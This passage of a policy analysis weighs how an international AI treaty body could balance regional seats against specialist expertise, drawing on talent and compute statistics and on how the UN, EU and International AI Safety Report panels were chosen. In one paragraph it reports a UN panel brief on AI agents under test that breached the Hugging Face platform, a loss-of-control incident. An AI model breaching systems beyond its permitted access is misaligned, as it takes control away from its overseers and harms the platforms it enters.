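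Chip expertise is concentrated in different places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and two of the three main suppliers of the fast memory these chips need are South Korean. A treaty body might well want a TSMC engineer's advice on whether factories could build tracking devices into chips. But Taiwan is not a UN member state, so a system that allocates seats by member state has no obvious place for its experts.

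Some countries outside the leading group also have strengths in particular fields. Stanford HAI compared AI specialists in 21 countries and found that Saudi Arabia had the largest share working on security, privacy and cryptography (15%) and South Korea the largest share working on hardware (20%).

### Where leading researchers train and work

Studies of AI talent often count researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2025. They use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the results for 2019 and 2022. The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors.

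| Year | First degree in China | First degree in the US | Working in China | Working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | Nearly half | – | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 | Half | 12% | 37% | 32% |

China has thus overtaken the United States as a place where AI researchers work, as well as where they come from. The pattern was similar at another leading conference in 2026, where mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half of the papers and the United States for about 32%, according to The Star's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026).

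These counts probably overstate China's share of the people who can build frontier AI. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion. Many leading American researchers, however, work in secretive companies that publish less. A skilled engineer at OpenAI who hasn't written a paper since 2022 doesn't appear in the 2025 figures.

China also has such engineers. A Hoover Institution study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that nearly all the researchers behind DeepSeek's five main papers had studied or trained in China, and about a quarter had also studied in the United States (cited in Fortune, 2026).

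The Economist also counted lead authors in 2025 by the country where they worked. The figures below sort those countries into the UN's regional groups, with the United States in the Western one.

| Regional group | Lead authors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 3,005 | 52% |
| Asia-Pacific | 2,711 | 47% |
| Eastern Europe | 34 | 0.6% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 0.2% |
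| Africa | 2 | 0.03% |

China and the United States together have 69% of all lead authors. Regional totals don't show this concentration. In the Asia-Pacific group, China alone has almost four-fifths of the lead authors, India has 28, and most of the group's 54 states have none.

Suppose these 5,761 people were the only candidates for a 20-seat panel with four seats for each group. In the earlier model of how a quota affects average scores, the best 20 would average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean. Under the quota, Latin America and the Caribbean would have to appoint four of its nine candidates. Africa would have to appoint both of its candidates, however they scored, and leave two seats empty. The 18 members would average about 2.0, a larger fall than in any of the earlier examples. The calculation is strict because it treats a NeurIPS paper as the only relevant qualification,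 which might suit a panel on training methods but not one with a broader task.

The pool looks far larger on a broader measure. Stanford HAI also reports a count of AI "authors and inventors", whom a data company identifies from published research, data and models. The count is 220,520 for the United States, 50,460 for India and 11,100 for Brazil, which had only three lead authors at NeurIPS. This broader count must include many people with modest expertise, and it leaves out China and lists no African country. But a region with thousands of candidates could fill four seats with little loss of expertise, so a treaty body should decide what qualifies someone before concluding that a region has nobody suitable.

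### Counting researchers by citizenship

As with IPCC authors, a country's pool of AI researchers grows if it includes citizens who work abroad. About 35% of the 2025 NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China. If the share is the same among lead authors, about 630 of the 1,810 in the United States would count as Chinese, and China's pool would grow by 29%.

India would gain proportionately far more. In 2019, 11% of the leading researchers at American institutions had a first degree from India, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. If that share still holds, India could add about 200 lead authors to the 28 who work there, making its pool eight times as large. If even 1% of the lead authors in the United States were African citizens, Africa's pool would rise from two to 20.

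These estimates are rough because people can study in one country and hold the passport of another, and some have become American citizens since they graduated. The estimates also don't show whether the researchers would want to serve, or whether a government would nominate someone who had left the country.

Many of these researchers have settled abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions six years later. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, more than half of them for one of seven technology giants. If seats are assigned by citizenship, an Asia-Pacific seat could therefore go to somebody who has spent a whole career in California and may know how companies train models but little about how AI affects schools in Bihar.

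### Notable models and computing capacity

Counts of models come closer to measuring who can build advanced AI. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, chosen for technical advances, historical significance or frequent citation. Using this list, Stanford HAI counted 50 models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

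A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution based there, so a joint project can count for two countries. The list also depends on Epoch AI's judgement and gives a modest advance the same weight as a breakthrough. It can't include models that companies have kept secret.

Computing capacity is another indirect measure of expertise. Engineers learn to manage very large training runs by working on them, which few can do without access to vast numbers of chips. Three Epoch AI publications estimate who has this access. *Geopolitics of AI* covers where the chips are, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers who owns them, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* covers which developers use the most.

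| Measure | Estimate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Location, chips since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% | Who owns or rents the chips |
| Ownership, end of 2025 | Five American companies over 70%, Chinese companies just over 5% | Smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad |
| Use, late 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI lead | How Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier AI and other work |

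The five big owners of AI chips are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and Google alone has about a quarter of the world's capacity. But owning chips doesn't mean a company knows how to train a frontier model with them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, and as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) indicates, most of the world's AI chips are used for work outside the frontier labs.

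Smuggling makes the Chinese figures especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total capacity, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the highest figure would leave China far behind the United States.

The United States has 5,427 data centres, Germany 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449. These counts are a poor guide to frontier AI because they include small server halls and vast AI sites alike. They may be a better guide to where a treaty body could find people who know how data centres run, whose knowledge would help if the body had to advise on inspections.

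### Why concentration in companies is a separate problem

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (92%) on their own and another five with universities. Universities produced only one without a company. OpenAI (19 models), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) together accounted for about 44% of the list.

When expertise is concentrated in a few countries, a body can reserve seats for regions, limit the number of members from any one country, or count citizens who live abroad. None of these measures would stop a single company from employing several members. Google could employ an Indian citizen in California, a British citizen in London and a Brazilian citizen in São Paulo. The three would satisfy a regional quota, but they would share an employer and its commercial interests, and would probably have similar duties of confidentiality.

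National figures can also overstate how well informed a country's independent experts are. A professor at an American university counts toward the American share of researchers, but may have no more access to an unreleased OpenAI model than a professor in Ghana. Appointing the American to a treaty body would improve the body's knowledge of published research but give it no inside knowledge of the companies.

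Counting models by the location of a company's headquarters can also understate a country's expertise. Stanford HAI credits the United Kingdom with only one notable model in 2025, although Google DeepMind is based in London. British members of an advisory body might therefore know much more about frontier training than this count suggests.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government before telling the public, and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the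 exact dates of discovery. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these discoveries lay behind a warning the US National Security Agency had already issued.

The companies disclosed that the weaknesses are mathematical, that they pose no immediate threat to the public, and that they don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms.

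Suppose a treaty body had to advise governments on how quickly to replace the encryption in their banks and hospitals. A cryptographer in Nairobi with no access to the findings could still do much of the work by listing the systems that use older methods, estimating the cost of replacing them, and checking that the new standards rest on different mathematics. Both companies have also moved up the replacement of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. They would be unlikely to take on that expense for a trivial problem, so an outsider has some reason to believe them.

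But the cryptographer couldn't work out how much computing power an attack would take, or how easily others might discover it. A poor country might reasonably replace its systems on the normal schedule if an attack would occupy a national laboratory for a year, but every month of delay would be dangerous if a criminal could do it on a laptop in an afternoon. Without the methods, an outside adviser has to rely on the companies and the US government for the fact that matters most to the timetable. A cryptographer at Stanford without special access would be in the same position, so changing the regional balance of the body wouldn't help.

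Outsiders could check more of what Anthropic had found earlier in the year. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but a human expert often has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

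Neither of those attacks affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish them at little risk. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, and publishing the methods could help attackers before defenders are ready. The secrecy seems justified, at least for a time, but it leaves outside advisers least able to check the most dangerous discoveries.

Appointing someone from Anthropic or OpenAI would only partly solve the problem. Because the companies have restricted access to the findings, an employee chosen for knowledge of model training might not have seen them, and one who had might not be free to discuss them. The other members would then have to decide whether to trust a colleague who could tell them a danger was urgent but couldn't explain why.

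### How much inside knowledge an advisory body needs

Much of an advisory body's work is judging evidence that others have produced, and far more people can do this than can build a frontier model. A toxicologist can assess a pesticide without knowing how to manufacture it. Similarly, a statistician can often tell whether a safety test had enough trials, and an economist can judge a study of job losses, without having trained a model.

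People outside frontier AI companies can produce a detailed assessment of frontier AI and use the companies mainly to correct it, as the *International AI Safety Report* shows. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Most of the writers worked at universities, research institutes or non-profits, and none listed a frontier AI company as their employer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed a draft, but the writers decided what to change.

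Still, the writers could assess only what companies and others had disclosed. For example, the report records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If the companies had not disclosed those results, the writers might not have known about the problem. A treaty body that sets technical limits would face this difficulty more often than one that summarises research, because it would need to anticipate models that nobody outside the companies has seen.

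Avoiding company employees did not produce a regionally balanced team either. Nearly all the writers' institutions were in Europe or North America, although the advisory panel included nominees from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines. The imbalance seems to reflect how the organisers recruited as well as where the experts were. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) records 377 participants from Brazil at ICLR, another leading AI conference, when it met in Rio de Janeiro. Many of them can presumably follow the research well enough to question it, although attending a conference doesn't make somebody an expert and the location clearly increased Brazilian attendance.

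Knowledge of AI's local effects is even more widely spread, and frontier companies have no particular advantage in it. A Nigerian doctor can ask a public chatbot in Hausa how to treat a snakebite and judge whether the answer would endanger a patient. An engineer in San Francisco who helped train the model but speaks no Hausa couldn't assess the answer. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Experts in places with little use may have fewer effects to study, but they are well placed to explain why people don't use the technology.

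A broad mandate increases the value of this knowledge. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, covers seven subjects. One is the science of AI and its likely progress. The others include health and education, the economy, human rights, culture and child safety, and a specialist in frontier training would need as much help as anyone else with much of that work. A body with such a mandate might need only a few members with recent experience inside a frontier company. A body that had to set limits on training runs would need more of them, and would have much more trouble finding them in every region.

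## How the first AI advisory bodies chose their members

By late 2026, three international bodies had chosen experts to advise governments on AI. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* has a chair, a writing team and a separate group of advisers whom governments nominate. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 60 experts to help it enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

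Unlike the Stockholm committee, none of these bodies recommends treaty amendments. The first two review existing research, and governments don't have to act on their findings. Their records can show whether an open call attracts candidates from every region and how hard governments will fight over who chooses the members, but not whether a government would accept a costly limit on its AI companies because it trusted the people who recommended it. The EU panel is a closer comparison because it advises on applying binding law. But it works for a central executive that also appoints its members, and a treaty would normally have no such executive.

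| | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report* | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 | Over 30 writers and 32 advisers (2026) | 60 |
| Role of governments | May nominate; General Assembly appoints | Nominate the advisers | Commission appoints |
| Nationality rule | At most two per nationality | One adviser per government | One to three per EU or associated country, if qualified |
| AI company staff | Eligible, at most two per employer | Companies comment on drafts | Ineligible |
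| Control of the text | Panel members | Chair and writers | Panel members |

### The dispute over who would choose the UN panel

Governments agreed in 2024 to create the UN panel, then spent eight months of 2025 negotiating how it would work. Developing countries, which negotiate as the Group of 77 and China, wanted something like the IPCC. In February the Group of 77 (2025) proposed a plenary of government representatives and a regionally balanced bureau elected by governments. Scientists would then go through a nomination and review process like the IPCC's. A month later the group said it "strongly rejects" a separate selection committee, which it considered unnecessary if governments elected the bureau.

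The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes richer countries as fervently opposed to any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented the developing countries in UN talks on AI, so he knows the dispute at first hand but from one side. Some governments wanted more control than others. Iran said that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", according to Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger*.

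Costa Rica and Spain, which led the talks, produced five drafts. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describe the first two. The final version is UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Version (2025) | Selection rule |
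|---|---|
| 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; General Assembly elects a separate advisory committee of 40 |
| 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 experts; governments elect half the committee and the Secretary-General names the rest |
| 4 June | After an open call, Secretary-General proposes a "closed list" of 40 for the Assembly to appoint, with due consideration to nominations from governments and others |
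| Later in June | The same without the word "closed", and with at most two people per nationality |
| 17 July | No mention of government nominations; at most two people per affiliation, but no limit by nationality |
| 26 August (adopted) | Due consideration to government nominations; at most two people per nationality or affiliation |

The sequence of changes is consistent with a bargain between the two sides, although the drafts don't show who asked for each one. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights group that followed the talks, reported in mid-June that the Group of 77 and China could not support the draft under discussion. The next version of the UN General Assembly text added the limit by nationality and a reference to "balanced geographic representation". The July version dropped both the nationality limit and the clause on government nominations, and the final version restored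 them.

Developing countries got much less than they had asked for. They got neither a plenary nor an elected bureau, and "due consideration" doesn't oblige the Secretary-General to pick any government nominees. When the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, the Group of 77 warned against mistaking its flexibility for willingness to compromise on its priorities, and repeated that it had wanted "meaningful participation in nomination processes". Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records.

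None of the last four versions reserved seats for each region. The May draft had tied the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to the five regional groups, but CADE notes that the June draft asked only for one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The governments disagreed mainly about nomination, and they could have opened nominations to everyone while still reserving regional seats.

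### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

The resolution required the Secretary-General to choose people for their "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields. The list also had to reflect several disciplines, balance geography and gender, and take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. The resolution combined these balance requirements with two caps. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but a conflict did not disqualify them. Only UN employees were barred outright.

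The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* invited applications for an unpaid position from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It attracted more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO reviewed them, according to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres proposed 40 names on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly voted eight days later.

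About one applicant in 65 won a place, compared with nearly one in five nominees for the IPCC's seventh report. Having so many applicants should have made it easier to balance regions without accepting weak candidates, provided enough of them came from each region.

The United Nations' *FAQ* gives the total number of applications and the criteria, but it does not explain how reviewers ranked applicants or provide a regional breakdown like the IPCC's. The UN's list of members also does not show which of them had a government's backing, so it is impossible to tell how much "due consideration" affected who was chosen.

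Oweke writes that governments also wanted to protect the panel from UN agencies, which compete for mandates and funding, and were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office nevertheless helped review the candidates and now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the other two bodies. The panel's findings don't need UN approval, so the office's role has less effect on the text.

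### Who sits on the UN panel

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives each member's nationality and a short biography. The table below sorts the members into the UN's regional groups, once by nationality and once by main workplace. It counts Türkiye, Israel and the United States with the Western group. Four members' biographies don't make clear where they work, so the table uses their region of nationality for both counts, which may understate the Western total by workplace.

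| Regional group | Proportional share of 40 seats | Members by nationality | Members by workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 6 | 15 | 22 |

By nationality, the Western group has two and a half times its proportional share of members, and every other group has less than its share. Africa has exactly one fifth of the members, the same as if the five groups were represented equally. The members are still spread far more evenly across regions than leading AI researchers, hardly any of whom work in Africa.

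Counting members by where they work puts seven more in the Western group. Four of the eight African members have their main posts outside Africa, at Princeton, ETH Zürich, the University of Luxembourg and Dalhousie University in Canada. At least one of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé in Luxembourg, keeps strong ties to Africa, having co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

The panel kept to its limit of two members per nationality, with two each from China, Germany and the United States and one each from 34 other countries. But at least seven members work at American institutions, and only two of them are American. The other five are nationals of Iran, Italy, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Princeton employs two of the seven, who count towards Africa and Eastern Europe. Because the limit applies to nationality rather than workplace, the panel could draw far more than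 two members from American institutions. This helps bring in expertise but does less to bring in knowledge of conditions in countries such as Senegal or Latvia.

The panel looks broader by geography than by discipline. About 30 of the 40 members are computer scientists, AI researchers or engineers. The others include two physicists, a physician, a philosopher of technology, a specialist in children's rights online and a journalist, Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Leslie Teo of Singapore is the only member whose biography mentions economics, although the economy is one of the seven subjects the panel must cover. About two-thirds of the members work mainly at universities.

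Oweke counts four members with primary posts at large American technology firms and doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence. The four work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, one at each, so none of these firms reached the limit of two members per affiliation. One of the four, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, is an Ethiopian who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, so he has both experience of working in Africa and a tie to industry.

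The UN accepted some risk of commercial influence with these appointments, but they don't necessarily bring much knowledge of how companies train frontier AI, which is the scarcest kind of expertise. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind leads work on AI research and healthcare, and Tadesse's laboratory develops AI for social projects. Maximilian Nickel of Meta is the only member whose biography describes research on frontier AI. No one from OpenAI or Anthropic is on the panel.

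### The vote in the General Assembly

The Assembly usually approves such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that governments approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

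The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer also quotes an American complaint about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and a refusal to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The complaint about transparency has some basis, because the UN has explained little about the ranking. But a government that thinks the UN shouldn't assess AI at all would probably have opposed any list, even one with more Americans.

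Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian institutions and a management role at a large state-owned bank. The official list names the Russian member as Andrei Neznamov, who works on AI governance, is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Neznamov serves in a personal capacity, like everyone else on the panel, but this evidently did not reassure Ukraine. The open call had not prevented the suspicion that government nominees attract.

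States voted on all 40 members together, so Ukraine could not vote against one without voting against the other 39. A single vote prevents hostile governments from removing individual members and keeps a carefully balanced list intact, but it also means that a well-founded objection to one person has no effect.

Most of the governments that spoke favoured the list. Although the Group of 77 (2026) had lost most of the argument over nominations, it supported the list and recognised Guterres's efforts to ensure broad geographical representation. Mexico praised the balance of regions and disciplines. The EU's speaker called the panel's independence essential to its legitimacy, and Britain's speaker said the same of rigour and the ability to reflect diverse perspectives. Britain also asked the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

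These statements are reasonable evidence that geography helped make the panel acceptable to developing countries. But they came before the panel had produced any findings, and accepting a panel requires almost nothing of a government. The voting rule also made agreement easier. If the Assembly had needed consensus, as many treaty conferences do in practice, either Paraguay or the United States could have stopped all 40 appointments.

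### Separating the writers from the governments' nominees

The *International AI Safety Report* separates the two functions that the UN panel combines. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for the report, and Britain's AI Security Institute helps provide its secretariat. Bengio chairs it and leads an expert writing team. Governments nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. According to the 2026 edition, these advisers "provided technical feedback only".

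A government's nominee can thus read and criticise the draft but cannot change it. This protects the writers' independence, but the group with the broadest geographical representation has the least control over the draft. The organisers also do not need to find frontier AI specialists in every country, since an adviser only has to judge a draft.

For the first edition, published in January 2025, 30 countries, the EU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the UN nominated advisers. Bengio and colleagues listed the advisers with their employers, which shows unusually clearly whom governments pick when they can choose freely. About half of the 30 countries chose someone from a ministry or another public agency. Kenya and Nigeria both sent ministry officials, while Brazil, Chile, China and India sent academics. Officials may be well placed to explain the report to their own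 governments, but they are unlikely to set aside their employers' positions.

The 2026 list includes 29 countries and the same three organisations. Every country from 2025 remains except the United States, whose 2025 adviser came from the Commerce Department. Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the new edition.

| Regional group | Countries in 2025 | Countries in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
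| Africa | 3 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 9 | 9 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 14 | 13 |

The United States probably did not leave because of the membership. The chair and the other 29 countries were the same in both years, but the United States had changed presidents in January 2025. The report still had American expertise because researchers stayed after their government left, as with the IPCC. At least nine of the 2026 writers worked at American universities, including Stanford, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon.

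The report also shares people with the other two bodies. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. Four other members of the UN panel have worked on the report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Balaraman Ravindran as India's adviser, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers. Appointing experienced people saves a new body time. But if the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* reach the same conclusion, a sceptical government can fairly point out that they are not fully independent of each other.

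### Nationality rules on the EU's panel

The EU's rules are the most detailed of the three. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, whom the Commission appoints after a public call. The panel must include one to three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the EU's single market. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, so a panel of 60 can have at most 12 members from elsewhere.

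A country gets its minimum seat only if one of its applicants meets the criteria and the panel can still cover the necessary fields, which include law and fundamental rights as well as technical subjects. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. Qualified applicants who are not chosen go on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace members who leave.

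The European Commission opened the call in June 2025 and announced the appointments a year later in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission's list, updated in November 2026, has 49 members from the EU and its three associated countries, one more than the minimum. All 27 EU countries have at least one, as do Iceland and Norway. Liechtenstein has none, presumably because no qualified person applied. Seven countries have the maximum of three: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden.

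The other 11 members include two each from Britain, Canada and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. As at the UN, nationality can be a poor guide to where someone works. Maksym Andriushchenko counts as one of the 11 because he is Ukrainian, although he works at an institute in Tübingen, Germany.

The EU result shows that a panel can guarantee each country a minimum number of seats and still select for specialised expertise. Its members have expertise in subjects as narrow as measuring computing power and testing the capabilities of general-purpose AI. However, the EU is a favourable case because it has many strong universities and few countries to satisfy. The panel's 60 seats are also twice the number needed to give every country one, so small countries could have a seat without taking many from large ones. A treaty with 193 parties would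 need 386 seats for the same margin.

The Commission was also much stricter than the UN about employers. Members of its panel can't be employees of a company that provides AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This would rule out the UN panel's members from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The EU panel relies on legal powers to learn what companies know. If a third of its members support a request, the EU's AI Office can have the Commission demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model. The office can refuse, and only the members working on that task see the answer. The UN panel has no comparable power, and a treaty body would have one only if governments wrote it into the treaty.

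EU members receive payment when the AI Office gives them a task, whereas the UN's members, like the IPCC's authors, work unpaid.

### Reactions to the first reports

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed and days before governments met in Geneva for their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Guterres, who had chosen the members, praising the report as "independent science, drawn from every region, and available to every government". He was clearly tying the report's value to the panel's membership.

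In an early critique, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, more so than earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU. Salvaggio attributed the omission to an apparent attempt to be neutral rather than to the four members who work for technology companies, and noted that the report elsewhere attributes harm to decisions about design and deployment. If Salvaggio is right, replacing some of the members would not have helped much. Requiring consensus among 40 people from 37 countries might even make bland wording more likely.

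The panel's second publication, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The brief concluded that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control such agents. The panel released it as an unedited advance version in September, while world leaders were in New York. A panel with no members from OpenAI could therefore assess an OpenAI incident within months, though Oweke had cautioned that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The EU's panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

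In a joint foreword to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the ministers Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of Britain commended the cooperation of more than 90 experts "from different continents, sectors, and areas of expertise". Both had reason to praise the report, since France was hosting the next summit and Britain was running the secretariat. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote a foreword in 2026, focused more on fair access to computing power and data than on who had written the report.

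Praise from sponsors is weak evidence that the choice of members changed anyone's view of the findings. A better test will come in 2027, when the UN panel presents its next report and the General Assembly can decide whether to continue its mandate. Governments that dislike the conclusions can then oppose continuing it, and the reasons they give may show how much they care who wrote the report.

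## Ways to combine regional seats with specialist knowledge

The UN Secretary-General could draw up a single list for the AI panel from a large pool of applicants. A treaty committee usually has fewer candidates, and several regional groups each fill their own share of the seats. Treaty bodies have tried various methods of getting specialists under these conditions. The evidence on how well these methods work comes mostly from membership lists and the bodies' own accounts.

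### Testing competence first

A competence test sets a minimum standard that candidates must meet before anyone considers their region. The Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol that gave credits for cutting emissions in developing countries, used one for its methodologies panel. The terms of reference from UNFCCC, the UN climate treaty's secretariat, required candidates to show technical experience, such as having applied the scheme's methods or drafted its project documents. The secretariat publicly called for applications and drew up a shortlist. The scheme's executive board then chose 15 members from the applicants, taking full account of regional balance.

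The order matters because a regional group that has already put forward one person per seat will take a rejection badly.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. Counting experience with the scheme's own documents favoured consultants who had already worked on its projects. An AI treaty that required experience of training a large model would exclude nearly everyone in Africa and Latin America. Candidates could instead explain, in anonymised answers, what is wrong with a flawed safety evaluation, a test that people who have never worked for an AI company could pass.

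UNFCCC has a procedure for the expert panels of the carbon market that governments created under the Paris Agreement. It includes criteria for evaluating members' performance after they join, as well as for selecting them.

### Asking for more names than seats

If a region must nominate more people than it has seats, the selectors can choose among them. Suppose a region has four seats and its governments choose nominees for reasons unrelated to expertise. On the scale used earlier, where the average candidate scores 0, four nominees would average 0. If the region had to nominate six people and the selectors took the best four, those four would average 0.48. The best four of eight would average 0.73, and the best four of 12 would average 1.02.

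The first extra nominees therefore help most. The gains would halve if the selectors' information correlated at only 0.5 with actual expertise, and would disappear if the region's first four nominees were already its best.

Requiring each government to nominate several candidates helps only if the number of seats is fixed and governments are willing to turn someone down. The rule can fail otherwise, as the seabed commission shows, because its Council elected every nominee. A government can also defeat the rule by listing its favourite alongside people who have no chance.

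A longer list might ease disputes within a region, since more countries could have a candidate on it. In 2025, two parties blocked the Eastern European group's nominations altogether. A longer list would not have helped there unless each government could also nominate directly.

### The Montreal Protocol's panel and committees

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and, under a later amendment, phases down hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) is the best-developed example of specialist groups working under a more representative body. Under the rules in force since 2012, set out in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, a main panel of 18 to 22 members oversees specialist committees of about 20 members each. About half the members at each level are meant to come from developing countries. The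 panel provides technical and economic information but, unlike the Stockholm committee, doesn't recommend policy.

Governments have more control over the main panel than over the committees. Only governments can nominate panel members, which they do through their national focal points, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for terms of up to four years. Committee co-chairs appoint committee members in consultation with the main panel. Co-chairs can also suggest people for a government to nominate, but they must consult the focal point of the expert's country. So specialists fill most of the seats, and each government keeps some say over its own nationals. All members serve in a personal capacity, and none can be a current representative of a party.

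The main panel can add comments to a committee's final report, but it must send the report to the parties with only editorial or factual corrections. This prevents people whom governments chose more directly from rewriting the specialists' findings. In practice, the two levels overlap heavily because the committees' co-chairs sit on the main panel.

TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) lists 21 main panel members as of May. Ten (48%) came from developing countries, and six were women. These counts exclude outside consultants.

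| Body | Members | From African countries |
|---|---|---|
| Main panel | 21 | 1 |
| Fire suppression | 20 | 2 |
| Foams | 19 | 1 |
| Methyl bromide (a fumigant) | 15 | 1 |
| Medical uses and chemicals | 39 | 3 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 42 | 3 |

The main panel has almost reached its goal for developing countries, yet it has only one African member, an Egyptian, and nobody from Eastern Europe. Ten members come from the UN's Western regional group, five from Asia-Pacific and five from Latin America. Balancing developed and developing countries can therefore leave some regions with few or no members. Africans hold ten of the 135 committee seats (7%), and only four of the ten are from sub-Saharan Africa. One of those four, from Burkina Faso, works for a firm in Bologna.

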